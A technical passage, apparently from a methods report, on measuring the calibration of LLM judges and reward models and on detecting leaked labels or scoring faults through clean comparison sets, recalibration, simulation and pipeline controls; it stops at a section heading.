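ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions that they wrote themselves and kept private. The questions fall into four groups of 50: spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the wording of well-known texts, and "unknowable" facts. One unknowable question asks for the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each model answered everything three times. The prompt asked for one of four options and a probability from 0 to 100, and it explained that 25 means guessing at random.

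Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score of any model, 0.103, with an accuracy of 76%. It was underconfident in all four groups. Its expected calibration error was 0.069, so its overall surplus is at most about +0.07, or about 14 missing errors in 200 questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was badly overconfident overall, with a calibration error of 0.344, but it was still slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions.

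On those questions, the stronger models typically gave 25% confidence but were right far more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues interpret this as underconfidence. In their account, the models recognize that they are guessing and fall back on the number for "I don't know". The prompt defines 25 that way, so a model could write it as a label without estimating its chance of being right.

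The answer options may also have made the right answers easier to guess. The researchers chose plausible wrong options, but plausible options may not be equally likely. If most kiosks in Madrid are one colour, a model that knows this can beat 25% without knowing anything about the particular corner. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 28% of the unknowable questions right, which suggests that the answers were not obvious. But 14 right answers out of 50 are compatible with a true rate between about 17% and 42%, and a model may know far more about Madrid than a person can look up in a minute.

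Both explanations could be true at once. Guessable options would explain why the models scored so well, and underconfidence would explain why they didn't state a higher probability. A few additional tests could show how much the options contribute:

- Give the models the four options without the question. If they still choose the right one more than a quarter of the time, the options contain clues.
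- Ask for a probability for every option. A model that gives its choice 45% in this format had information that its earlier answer of 25% left out.
- Write new questions whose right answer comes from a random draw among four equally common options, such as the colour of a ball taken from a bag. Without clues, accuracy should fall to 25%.

The random draws would also test for a leak. No model can reliably beat 25% on them through general knowledge, so one that reliably scored higher must have seen leaked answers.

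### Overconfident judges

Most studies of judge models find overconfidence. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of responses, one correct and one with a subtle mistake. GPT-4o was right on 49.7% of the pairs, about chance, and its expected calibration error was 39 percentage points. If all of that is overconfidence, its mean confidence was about 89%. The best judge, Qwen3-235B, was right on 77.4%, with a calibration error of 12 points. Mistral-Nemo scored 20.3%, far below chance, either because the wrong responses were more attractive or because the scoring counted unusable verdicts as errors. Its calibration error of 74 points may therefore not be due to its confidence alone.

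The five classifier-style judges that Liu and colleagues tested for detecting hallucinations were also overconfident. Mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.18 for gpt-6-luna and by 0.04 to 0.12 for the other four. The gap was 0.16 for gpt-6-sol, the general-purpose model used for comparison, which gave at least 90% confidence to 88% of its verdicts. Those verdicts included 69% of its errors. Among the five classifiers, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in the gap and the model explained 15%. A judge therefore has no single normal gap that users could apply to every benchmark.

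Questions of taste show a similar pattern. *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026) compared models with a panel of people on 24 pairs of visualizations. Its baseline was a simulated predictor that was perfectly calibrated but noisy, because it had only ten samples per pair. This predictor was more certain than the panel on 11 pairs on average and 15 at most. The leading models were more certain than the panel on 21 to 24 pairs.

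Judges also look better calibrated on easier benchmarks. Radharapu and colleagues asked Llama 70B for its confidence on two sets of response pairs. The calibration error was 0.145 on JudgeBench and 0.045 on RewardBench, where judges are more accurate. The researchers point out that high confidence happens to match accuracy on an easy dataset, because most verdicts there are right.

Token probabilities may not help if the judge reasons in writing before giving its verdict. Michael and colleagues note that once a model has written that the answer should be C, the probability it then assigns to the token "C" is weak evidence that C is correct. In the three models they compared, token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidences.

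### Calibration of reward models

A reward model's confidence depends on the scale of its rewards. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 2.2 between two rewards means 90% confidence. Halving every reward would change no verdicts, but it would reduce the difference to 1.1 and the confidence to 75%. The expected number of errors per 100 such verdicts would rise from 10 to 25.

Published calibration errors vary widely. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) measured an error of 26.7% on RewardBench for Qwen-2.5-32B before any reward-model training. Two versions trained with the paper's methods had errors of 10.6% and 5.2%. Accuracy also improved, from 69.6% to 81.0% and 90.9% respectively. *Calibrated Preference Learning* likewise found a strong but imperfect correlation between accuracy and calibration, so a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee usable confidences.

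Process reward models score a solution step by step while another model is still writing it, and developers often read the score as the probability that the finished solution will be correct. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) compared these scores with how often the writing model reached a correct answer when it completed each partial solution many times. The scores were too high, especially for weaker writing models and for competition problems harder than the ones the reward models had trained on. This is partly because success depends on which model finishes the solution, and the reward model doesn't receive that information.

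Developers can convert reward differences into probabilities after training. *WildReward* (2026) fitted a conversion on half of a benchmark and found a calibration error below 3% on the other half, a good result for items of the same kind. Roitman warns that the right conversion differs between tasks such as coding questions and creative writing, and that it shifts when developers use the reward model to train another model, because that model's responses keep changing.

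### How overconfidence hides a fault

Suppose a judge states 95% confidence on each of 200 items but is normally right on only 80%. This gap of 0.15 is close to gpt-6-sol's. The stated confidences imply 10 errors, but the judge makes about 40 even without a fault. Now suppose the labels of some items leak, and the judge gets all of those items right without becoming more confident.

| Share of items leaked | Errors | Agreement surplus |
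|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | −0.15 |
| 50% | 20 | −0.05 |
| 75% | 10 | 0 |
| 92.5% | 3 | +0.035 |

The judge still looks overconfident with half the labels leaked, and it looks perfectly calibrated with three quarters leaked. The p-value for too few errors falls below 0.01 only at three errors or fewer, when more than nine in ten labels have leaked. Detection becomes even harder if leaked labels also make the judge more confident.

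Anyone who knew that this judge is normally right 80% of the time would easily notice the smaller leak. They would expect 40 errors, and the probability of 20 or fewer at that accuracy is about 0.0001.

### The clean comparison set

The remedy for both false alarms and hidden faults is to measure the grader's normal surplus first and then test for a change. This requires a clean comparison set, which is a set of items with trusted labels that the grader cannot have seen. The evaluators run the grader on it with the same prompt and the same method of reading confidence as on the benchmark. They then compare the two surpluses:

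change = surplus on the benchmark − surplus on the clean set

standard error = √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items in the benchmark and the clean set, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances of y − c (outcome minus stated confidence) in the two sets. Suppose the overconfident judge gets 160 of 200 clean items right and 180 of 200 benchmark items. Its surplus is −0.15 on the clean items and −0.05 on the benchmark, a change of +0.10. The standard error is 0.035, so z is 2.8 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.002. With only 50 clean items, the standard error would be 0.06 and the p-value about 0.05. The clean set has to be about as large as the benchmark, or it will contribute most of the standard error.

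The same comparison prevents the false alarm on easy questions. If a grader has a surplus of +0.115 on both a clean set and the benchmark, nothing has changed, even if the plain error count has a very small p-value.

This works only if the clean items are as difficult as the benchmark. In LifeEval the surplus was −0.246 on the hardest questions and +0.115 on the easiest. An evaluator who measured the normal surplus on the hardest questions and then tested the easiest would find a change of 0.36 even if nothing were wrong. Difficulty has to be matched using something other than how often the grader gets the items right, because a leak changes that rate. Human ratings and the procedure that produced the items are two alternatives. The safest choice is probably new items that the benchmark's makers write under the same rules after the grader's training has ended, and that people label without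 seeing the grader's verdicts.

### Recalibration and its transfer

Evaluators can use the clean set to correct the confidences and then run the ordinary error count, instead of comparing surpluses. The two most common corrections adjust the logit of a confidence c, ln(c/(1 − c)). Temperature scaling divides the logit by a fitted number T and converts the result back into a probability. With T = 2.12, a stated 95% becomes 80%, which is the correction required for the judge in the example. Platt scaling multiplies the logit by one fitted number and adds another, so it can also shift all the confidences up or down.

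The correction must be fitted on labels from outside the benchmark under suspicion, because otherwise it can hide a leak. Suppose a judge states 95% confidence and a leak raises its agreement with the labels from 80% to 90%. A correction fitted on half of that benchmark would turn 95% into 90%. The other half would then contain about as many errors as expected, so the leak would go undetected. For the same reason, a low calibration error after a split like the one in *WildReward* is no evidence that a benchmark is clean.

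A correction fitted elsewhere may not suit the benchmark, though. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) examined this with 13 judges and eight domains, including mathematics, code and summarization. Each judge stated the probability that a given answer was correct. Afrin and Shihab fitted corrections in one domain, applied them in another, and checked whether the Brier score improved on held-out answers. They tested 1,176 such transfers. The table covers the main group of 448, with eight small open models as judges.

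| Correction | Labels used to fit it | Mean change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 24 from another domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from another domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the same domain | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the same domain | −0.171 | 9% |

Sixteen labels from the right domain corrected confidence better than 24 from another. Temperature scaling transferred between domains better than Platt scaling. With so few labels, a fifth of the Platt corrections fitted in another domain gave nearly every answer the same confidence. Even the best method left an average calibration error of 0.254. Some of that is noise, since each check used only 24 answers, but the corrected confidences were clearly not good enough for an error count.

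Corrections fitted on another domain did more harm to stronger judges, which had less to correct. For four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling from another domain made 55% of transfers worse. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it worsened the Brier score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling with 16 labels from the right domain improved it by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab call the trend suggestive because the Claude result comes from a single model.

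Evaluators may not be able to predict a bad transfer from the difference in accuracy between the two domains. The correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it dropped to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers.

A short proof in the paper shows that every method needs labels from the new domain. Suppose two domains have items that look the same to the judge, but 25% of the answers are correct in one and 75% in the other. Without labels, the judge has to state the same probability in both, so it will be off by at least 25 percentage points in at least one.

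A good correction needs labels from the suspect benchmark's own domain, but the benchmark's labels are the ones in doubt. Relabelling some of its items would deal with a faulty key, but if the grader had already seen those items in training, the evaluator would need new ones. Sixteen would be too few, because for a judge that is right 80% of the time, the standard error of the surplus is 0.10 with 16 items, and reducing it to 0.02 takes 400.

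Recalibration can even create a surplus of correct verdicts relative to stated confidence. Radharapu and colleagues trained a small linear model to predict from a judge's internal activations whether its verdict would be right. For Qwen 32B, this reduced the calibration error on JudgeBench from 0.107 to 0.059, but increased it on the easier RewardBench from 0.027 to 0.106 because the new confidences were too cautious. If all of that error were underconfidence, the judge would make about 320 fewer errors on RewardBench's roughly 3,000 items than its confidences predict, which would look like an overwhelming anomaly in an error count.

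### Confidence lowered on purpose

A model's owner can also make it underconfident deliberately. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a lender whose model declines to decide whenever its confidence is low. By lowering the model's confidence for a chosen group of applicants, the lender could send them into a long manual review without rejecting them. An audit of accuracy would not detect this, because the model's predictions stay correct.

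The researchers built such an attack by training the model towards nearly equal probabilities for all labels on a targeted group, with a small extra share for the correct label. With two labels and an extra share of 0.20, the correct label gets 0.20 + 0.80/2 = 60%. In a dataset of loans, they targeted applicants under 35 with low credit scores who wanted money for home improvements, about 2% of the total. The model's overall accuracy hardly changed, from 91.7% to 91.8%, and it was right on 93.7% of the targeted group.

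Their defence is a calibration check on a reference set. The auditor sorts the predictions into confidence bands and raises an alarm if the gap between confidence and accuracy in any band exceeds a threshold. For the loans, the attack raised the overall calibration error only from 0.009 to 0.029, but the gap in the band it targeted was 0.11. In a second test, the model estimated ages from photographs and the attack targeted white men, who made up 23% of the data. The overall calibration error rose from 0.07 to 0.17, and the gap in the targeted band was 0.33. A cryptographic zero-knowledge proof lets the owner show that the confidences come from the model in use, without revealing the model.

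This is direct evidence that a calibration check can catch a planted fault, although the fault here was in the confidences, not in the labels or the scoring. The check depended on a known baseline, since the researchers had calibrated each model by temperature scaling before they attacked it. They warn that miscalibration can also arise by accident, so a failed check should prompt an investigation rather than be treated as proof of tampering. The check also became less effective as they removed members of the targeted group from the reference set.

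The owner of a grader could use the opposite trick and raise its confidence on items whose labels had leaked. The grader would then predict almost no errors on those items, so the lack of errors would not look suspicious. A clean comparison set could reveal the overconfidence only if the grader's confidence had also risen on the clean items.

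## Simulating the pipeline to see what chance and known faults produce

The error count assumes independent errors, but benchmark items often come in related groups, such as several questions about one document or rewordings of one template. A judge that misreads the document will probably misgrade several of those questions.

### Correlated errors

In the example of 200 answers, the judge's confidences implied 26 errors and it made nine. Suppose the answers fall into 20 groups, each made up of ten students' answers to the same exam question, and the judge gives every answer in a group the same confidence. Let v be the variance of each error and ρ the correlation between errors on two answers in the same group. If ρ is 0, the errors are independent. If ρ is 1, the judge always gets both answers right or both wrong. In a group of m answers there are m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of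 ρv each, so the variance of the group's error count is:

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is called the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) traces it to surveys that sampled people within neighbourhoods. If ρ is 0.3, the factor for groups of ten is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. This raises the variance of the judge's error count from 20.8 to 77, and the standard deviation from 4.56 to 8.77. The expected count is still 26, but nine errors are now 1.9 standard deviations too few instead of 3.6.

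Even a weak correlation matters in large groups. With 50 items per group and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 3.45.

Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which here is 200/3.7, or 54. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls using this number in the ordinary binomial formula a first-order heuristic, because the design effect corrects only the variance. It recommends the beta-binomial distribution instead. In that model, each group has its own error probability, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose mean is 1 − c. Errors within a group then occur independently with that probability. The two parameters of the beta distribution add up to 1/ρ − 1, so a higher correlation makes the error probabilities vary more between groups.

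The choice makes a large difference for perfect scores. In the table, we use the earlier 100 exam answers at 90% confidence and assume groups of ten with ρ = 0.3.

| Method | Chance of no errors in 100 |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.003% |
| Binomial with the effective sample size of 27 | 5.8% |
| Beta-binomial | 1.2% |

For the judge with nine errors, the beta-binomial p-value is 0.017, or about one in 59 instead of one in 35,000. The result no longer passes a threshold of 0.01.

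The value of ρ therefore needs evidence. It is better to estimate it from the clean comparison set than from the suspect benchmark, because nine errors give little information about how errors cluster, and a fault may have removed the clusters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard error formula that needs no separate estimate of ρ, because it sums the products of the deviations for every pair of scores in the same group. But when a grader has a perfect score, every deviation is zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero.

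Differences in difficulty can look like correlation. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured the correlation between repeated verdicts on the same response, separately for correct and incorrect responses. Pooling the two groups would have produced a large design effect even for an accurate model, because it accepts correct responses and rejects incorrect ones. An estimate of ρ for the error count should similarly use y − c, the outcome minus the stated confidence, to exclude differences in difficulty that the confidences already reflect.

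The number of groups matters as well as the number of items. Anglin simulated a classifier that was right 90% of the time on average but did better on some people's writing than on others'. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, a 95% interval that resampled whole people contained the true accuracy 91.7% of the time. Also resampling the texts within each person raised that to 94.7%. Both methods included a small correction for accuracies near 100%. A clean set with 600 items from 20 documents could similarly make an estimate look more precise than it is.

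### Simulating from stated confidence

Formulas become awkward when groups differ in size, confidences vary within a group, or the pipeline filters items before scoring. Simulation can handle all of these. The basic method is consistency resampling, which Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, take from earlier work on weather forecasts. It generates outcomes as if the stated probabilities were exactly right, then compares the real result with the simulated ones. For a grader, it could run like this:

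1. Save the verdict, stated confidence and group of every item.
2. For each item, draw "right" with probability c and "wrong" with probability 1 − c. Draw the items of a group together, so that their errors have the chosen correlation.
3. Write a simulated answer key. If the draw is "right", the label equals the grader's verdict. If it is "wrong", the label is the opposite one.
4. Run the real filters and the real scoring code on the saved verdicts and the simulated key, and record the number of errors.
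5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 10,000 times.
6. Count the runs with as few errors as the real result or fewer. Add one to this count and to the number of runs, and divide. The result is the p-value.

The beta distribution works for step 2 if all the confidences in a group are equal. If they differ, each group can get one random draw from a normal distribution, and each item can get its own. An item is wrong if a weighted sum of the two draws passes a cut-off, which is set so that the probability of an error is exactly 1 − c. A larger weight on the group's draw makes the errors more correlated.

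Before looking at the p-value, the evaluator should check that the simulated error counts average 26, as the confidences imply. If the scoring code counts some errors as matches, the simulated average will be lower. The bug would also lower the real count, so the real result could look ordinary compared with the simulated ones.

Ten thousand runs are too few to measure a probability of one in 35,000, because on average fewer than one run would show such a low count. The exact calculation is better when errors are independent.

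*Classifier Calibration* (2021) keeps the predictions fixed and redraws only the labels, as in the steps above. In its small example, the measured calibration error was 0.179, and only about 1.6% of 1,000 simulated label sets gave a larger one. Vaicenavicius and colleagues also resample the predictions. Keeping the predictions fixed suits a suspect benchmark, because the question is about one particular set of items.

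### Why a calibrated grader rarely gets a calibration error of zero

Simulation is especially important for expected calibration error (ECE), because even a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE above zero in a finite sample. By chance, accuracy is higher than stated confidence in some confidence bands and lower in others, and these gaps don't cancel because ECE averages their absolute values.

Even if the judge were perfectly calibrated and its errors independent, its ECE on the 200 answers would average about 0.03 with the three confidence bands. Splitting the same answers into 20 bands of ten would raise that average to 0.08 with the same judge. The agreement surplus would average zero in both cases.

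*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) measured this bias using confidences modelled on those of real image classifiers. In a million simulations of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 200 items, the measured error was systematically large. With 5,000 items, the measured error could still be two percentage points too high. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models and depended on how the confidences were spread. With 200 items, a measured error of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%.

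They also tested how often a measured calibration error reveals real miscalibration when the false-alarm rate is 5%. Detecting a true error of 2% took more than 10,000 items. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. These figures apply to binned calibration error, not the error count, which can detect a smaller surplus because all the missing errors add up in the same direction.

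The raw calibration errors of two graders are hard to compare. Vaicenavicius and colleagues point out that a model with the larger measured error can pass a resampling test that the other fails, because the two measurements differ in bias and noise. To judge whether an ECE of 0.08 is unusual, an evaluator can compare it with simulated ECEs for a calibrated grader with the same confidences, groups and bands.

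### Adding a known fault to the simulation

The same program can simulate a suspected fault. It draws a simulated key, alters the labels or scores as the fault would, and counts the remaining errors. The table shows how often different assumptions would produce nine or fewer errors in the 200 answers. Only the second row assumes correlated errors.

| Assumption | Average errors | Runs with nine or fewer |
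|---|---|---|
| Calibrated judge, sound pipeline | 26 | 0.003% |
| The same, with groups of ten and ρ = 0.3 | 26 | 1.7% |
| The scoring code counts a random tenth of the items as matches, whatever the verdict | 23.4 | 0.02% |
| Reviewers change half of the labels that differ from the judge's verdict | 13 | 15% |
| The judge's true error probabilities are half of those it states | 13 | 15% |

A bug that affects a tenth of the items would explain little of the result, so an investigator who finds one should keep looking. The last two rows give exactly the same distribution of errors because, in both, each verdict independently has half the stated probability of ending up as a disagreement. Telling an underconfident judge from biased reviewers therefore requires outside evidence, such as a clean comparison set or a record of which labels the reviewers changed.

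### Simulation-based calibration

Besides counting matches, some evaluators use a judge's verdicts to estimate how often another model's responses are good. Simulation-based calibration can find mistakes in that calculation.

The judge's error rates enter the calculation through two numbers. Sensitivity is the probability that the judge passes a good response, and specificity is the probability that it rejects a bad one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

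true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and passes 66% of the responses. The corrected rate is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36/0.6 = 60%. If 60 out of 100 responses are good, the judge would pass 54 of them and 12 of the 40 bad ones, which makes 66. With these error rates, the uncorrected rate is too high when the true pass rate is below 75% and too low when it is above.

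A Bayesian version of the calculation starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the pass rate before any data. It combines the prior with the verdicts to give a posterior, the distribution after the data. The program usually returns random draws from the posterior. A coding mistake may make the posterior too narrow, too wide or centred on the wrong value, and this is hard to notice because the true pass rate is unknown.

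Simulating one dataset with a known pass rate is an obvious check, but Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, explain why it can mislead. Correct code can miss the true value in an unlucky dataset, while faulty code that greatly exaggerates the uncertainty will appear to find it. Their method repeats the check over the whole prior. For the pass rate, it would work as follows:

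1. Draw a true pass rate from the prior, for instance any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability.
2. Simulate 200 responses, each good with that probability, and simulate the judge's verdicts from its sensitivity and specificity.
3. Run the inference code on the verdicts and take 99 independent draws from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the 99 draws are below the true pass rate. This count is the rank, a whole number from 0 to 99.
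5. Repeat 2,000 times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the code is correct, the true value behaves like one more draw from the posterior, so every rank is equally likely. Each of the 100 ranks should come up about 20 times. The counts will vary by chance, but nearly all of them should fall between about 10 and 32.

The shape of the histogram helps to identify a mistake. A U shape means that the posteriors are too narrow, so the true value often falls below or above nearly all the draws and gets a rank close to 0 or 99. A hump in the middle means that they are too wide, so the true value usually falls near the centre of the draws. A slope means that they are biased. If the estimates are too high, few draws fall below the true value and low ranks become too common. Correlated draws produce spikes at both ends, even if the posterior is right.

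If the code treated the judge as perfect, it would overestimate every pass rate below 75% and underestimate every rate above it. The histogram would have a tall spike at the low end and a smaller one at the high end.

A subtler mistake is to measure sensitivity and specificity on a few labelled responses and treat them as exact. In the example, with 200 verdicts, the standard error of the corrected pass rate is 0.056 if both numbers are known. By the variance formula of Lee, Zeng and colleagues, it is 0.082 if they are estimated from only 50 good and 50 bad responses labelled by people. Code that leaves out this extra uncertainty should produce a U shape, provided that each simulation run draws new values of sensitivity and specificity and new labelled responses. Villejo, Martino and colleagues found the equivalent mistake in models that link weather to disease (*Validating Uncertainty Propagation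 Approaches for Two-Stage Bayesian Spatial Models Using Simulation-Based Calibration*, 2025). Feeding the first model's estimates into the second as if they were exact made the final uncertainty too small.

Faulty code can still produce flat histograms. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, note that earlier versions of the method could never detect a posterior that equals the prior. Code that ignored the judge's verdicts would return draws from the prior. The true pass rate is also drawn from the prior, so the ranks would be uniform and the code would pass. To catch this fault, they propose also ranking a quantity that depends on the data. They recommend the likelihood, which is the probability of the simulated verdicts at a given pass rate. The verdicts are usually far more probable at the true pass rate than at random draws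 from the prior, so the true pass rate's likelihood would rank noticeably high.

Correct code can also give a nearly useless answer. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) applied the method to a model of how language models make choices under uncertainty. The model passed even though the choices provided little information about the beliefs and utilities it was meant to estimate. A flat histogram confirms that the stated uncertainty is right, however large that uncertainty is.

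Talts and colleagues stress that the method checks only the computation, under an assumed model. The simulation gives every dataset clean labels and never uses the real ones, so it cannot show whether the real labels are clean. If they leaked to the judge before anyone measured its sensitivity, the inference code would still pass every test and would return a precise but wrong pass rate.

### Running controls through the real pipeline

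Controls use the real files and scripts. The evaluator makes a change whose correct effect is known in advance, runs the pipeline and compares the result with the expected one.

The control has to go through the same code as the real data. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, give an example from brain imaging, where a classifier tries to tell two experimental conditions apart. They constructed data that depended only on whether a trial came first or second, and balanced the order of the conditions across four runs. The classifier should have scored 50% but scored 0%, because leaving out one run for testing upset the balance in the other three, so it learned the wrong order for the run it was tested on. A conventional control, a t-test on reaction times with the same pattern, did not detect the problem because it used all four runs together, where the order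 was still balanced.

The table gives the results a sound pipeline should produce for the judge with nine errors in 200, if the judge marks 120 answers as correct and the key marks 115.

| Control | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Reassign all the labels at random | Agreement falls from 95.5% to about 51.5% |
| Reverse 20 randomly chosen labels | Agreement falls to about 86.4% |
| Replace the students' answers with blanks | The judge marks every answer as incorrect |
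| Replace the judge's replies with blanks | The scoring code counts no matches |
| Add an exact copy of every item | Agreement and p-value stay about the same |

#### Shuffled labels

With shuffled labels, the judge and the key agree only by chance. Both labels should be "correct" on 0.6 × 0.575 = 34.5% of answers and "incorrect" on 0.4 × 0.425 = 17%, so expected agreement is 51.5%. With 200 items, about 95% of shuffles should give between 45% and 58%. The expected value depends on the balance of the labels. If the judge and the key each marked 90% of the answers as correct, chance agreement would be 82%, and an evaluator who expected 50% would suspect a fault that did not exist.

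Shuffling the labels at two different points can help locate a fault. If the evaluator shuffles them after the judge has run and agreement is still well above chance, something is wrong in the later steps, perhaps because the scoring code compares the key with itself or a filter drops disagreements. If agreement falls to about chance in that test but stays high when the evaluator shuffles the labels before the judge runs, the labels are probably reaching the judge through its input.

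A high score can pass the shuffling control and still come from an unintended shortcut. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, used shuffling to check a perfect score. A simple classifier identified which of two datasets a brain recording came from without error, using features from any of five pretrained models. With shuffled labels, its score fell to between 0.488 and 0.506, where 0.5 is chance, so the perfect score depended on the real labels and not on the scoring alone. It still had no clear scientific meaning, because the datasets differed in equipment, patients and processing, and Zare could not separate these causes.

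Shuffling also cannot detect labels that the judge memorized in training. Such a judge would match the original labels but agree with the shuffled ones only by chance, as an honest judge would.

#### Deliberately wrong labels

Reversing 20 randomly chosen labels turns about 19 matches into disagreements and one disagreement into a match, for a net loss of about 18 matches. If agreement hardly changes, either the scoring code is not reading the altered key or the judge's verdicts are changing with it. The individual verdicts distinguish the two, because a judge that changes its verdict on many of the altered items but few of the others must be getting the labels from somewhere.

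A judge may have seen the reference answer even if its verdict stays the same when that answer is changed. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 judge models to mark candidate answers to questions against a reference answer. In some trials they replaced the reference with a wrong answer. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o gave the right verdict 98.5% of the time with the original references but only 49.8% with random wrong ones. It often rejected candidates that matched the reference it had been given. GPT-5's figures were 97.6% and 95.3%.

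The effect was smaller when the wrong answer was plausible, and almost disappeared when it matched the judge's own answer. Planted labels should therefore be plausible, and they work best on items where the judge is unsure. Even then, only a change of verdict is informative, because an unchanged verdict may mean either that the judge ignored the label or that the label was missing from its input.

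Deliberately wrong submissions test a grader in a similar way. *Screen2Bench* (2026) used them on tasks where an AI agent operates a web page and a program checks the result. Of 46 tasks made by a baseline method with Claude Opus 5.5, 40 failed at least one of six tests. In 32 of those, the checking program accepted a wrong execution. It accepted unfinished work in 27 tasks and a wrong typed or selected value in 29. The paper's own method, using the same model, produced 40 tasks, of which only three failed any test. These results are direct evidence that planted errors can expose faulty graders, though these graders were programs that gave no confidence.

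#### Empty submissions

An empty submission should never pass. *CFAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on construction finance, reports that a do-nothing policy scored zero on all 40 tasks and one that replays the correct actions scored 100%. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) also checks that an agent cannot complete a task by calling "finish" immediately. Testing a correct submission is just as necessary, because a grader that rejects everything would also reject an empty one.

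A simple policy that acts can be more revealing than one that does nothing. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested a script that had no memory and accepted every booking request. When a gate blocked the bookings that its records marked as violations, the script scored 0.99 or 1.00. The researchers concluded that the score in this setting measured whether the gate's records were correct, not how well the agent behaved. A comparable control for a judge is a script that always outputs "correct". It should agree with the key on exactly 57.5% of the 200 answers, and any other figure indicates a fault.

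A benchmark can pass such controls and still be incomplete, because the controls test only the checks it already has. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests whether agents respect limits on their authority, rejected empty submissions, refusals and altered targets in all 142 tasks, and replaying 10,350 saved attempts reproduced every score. Yet the same audit found that 22 tasks had no check for harm when the agent was authorized to act.

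#### Duplicated items

If the evaluator adds a copy of every item, the judge should agree with the key as often as before, apart from small random changes in its replies. The error count doubles to 18 and the expected count to 52. A program that treats the copies as new evidence will move z from −3.7 to −5.3 (without the continuity correction). A program that correctly groups each item with its copy, with ρ = 1, will get a design effect of 2 and leave z at −3.7. Adding copies also tests the filter that should remove duplicates and the code that joins verdicts to labels by identifier.

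The test for leaks is sharper if the two copies are identical except that one is labeled "correct" and the other "incorrect". A judge that cannot see the labels then has an expected agreement of exactly 50%, however good or bad it is. If it gives both copies in each of 100 pairs the same verdict, it matches exactly 100 of the 200 labels. Agreement well above 50% means that the labels are affecting the verdicts or the scoring. A judge that memorized the original labels would still score 50%, so the test detects only leaks that occur while the pipeline is running.

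## How leaked labels change agreement and confidence

A leak that enters the pipeline after the grader gives its verdict raises agreement with the key but cannot change a confidence that the pipeline has already saved, so it adds to the agreement surplus. A leak that reaches the grader before the verdict, through its training data or prompt, can raise confidence along with agreement, so the surplus may stay near zero or even turn negative.

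Suppose a calibrated judge marks 100 exam answers with 90% confidence, so it normally makes about ten errors. The labels for 60 answers then leak, and the judge matches the answer key on all of them. It still makes about four errors on the other 40, so agreement rises to about 96%. How far agreement exceeds confidence depends on how the leak changes the judge's confidence.

| Confidence after the leak | Mean confidence | Expected errors | Observed errors | Agreement surplus |
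|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 90% | 90% | 10 | 4 | +0.06 |
| Rises to 99% on the leaked answers | 95.4% | 4.6 | 4 | +0.006 |
| Rises to 99% on all the answers | 99% | 1 | 4 | −0.03 |

If confidence stays at 90%, the p-value for four errors or fewer is 0.024. If confidence rises only on the leaked answers, the judge looks almost perfectly calibrated. If it rises on every answer, the judge looks overconfident. Such a rise could happen when training on the leaked items makes the judge more confident about similar ones.

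### Routes and their predicted signs

The table lists common ways that labels leak. The predictions come from reasoning about the order of events in the pipeline, though a study of medieval handwriting provides figures for related items.

| Route | Agreement | Confidence | Predicted surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader memorized the test items in training | Rises | Usually rises | Near zero, but either sign is possible |
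| The prompt contains the reference answer | Rises | Rises if the grader relies on the answer | Near zero, or positive if the grader states its habitual number |
| Related items are in both the training and the test data | Rises | Rises | Either sign |
| The key contains the grader's own verdicts | Rises | Does not change | Positive |
| A script drops disagreements before scoring | Rises | Rises slightly | Positive |
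| The evaluators publish the best of several runs | Rises | Changes little | Slightly positive |

Many pipelines give the judge the reference answer on purpose. This is a leak only if the published score is supposed to measure how well the judge grades without it.

#### Keys built from the grader's own verdicts

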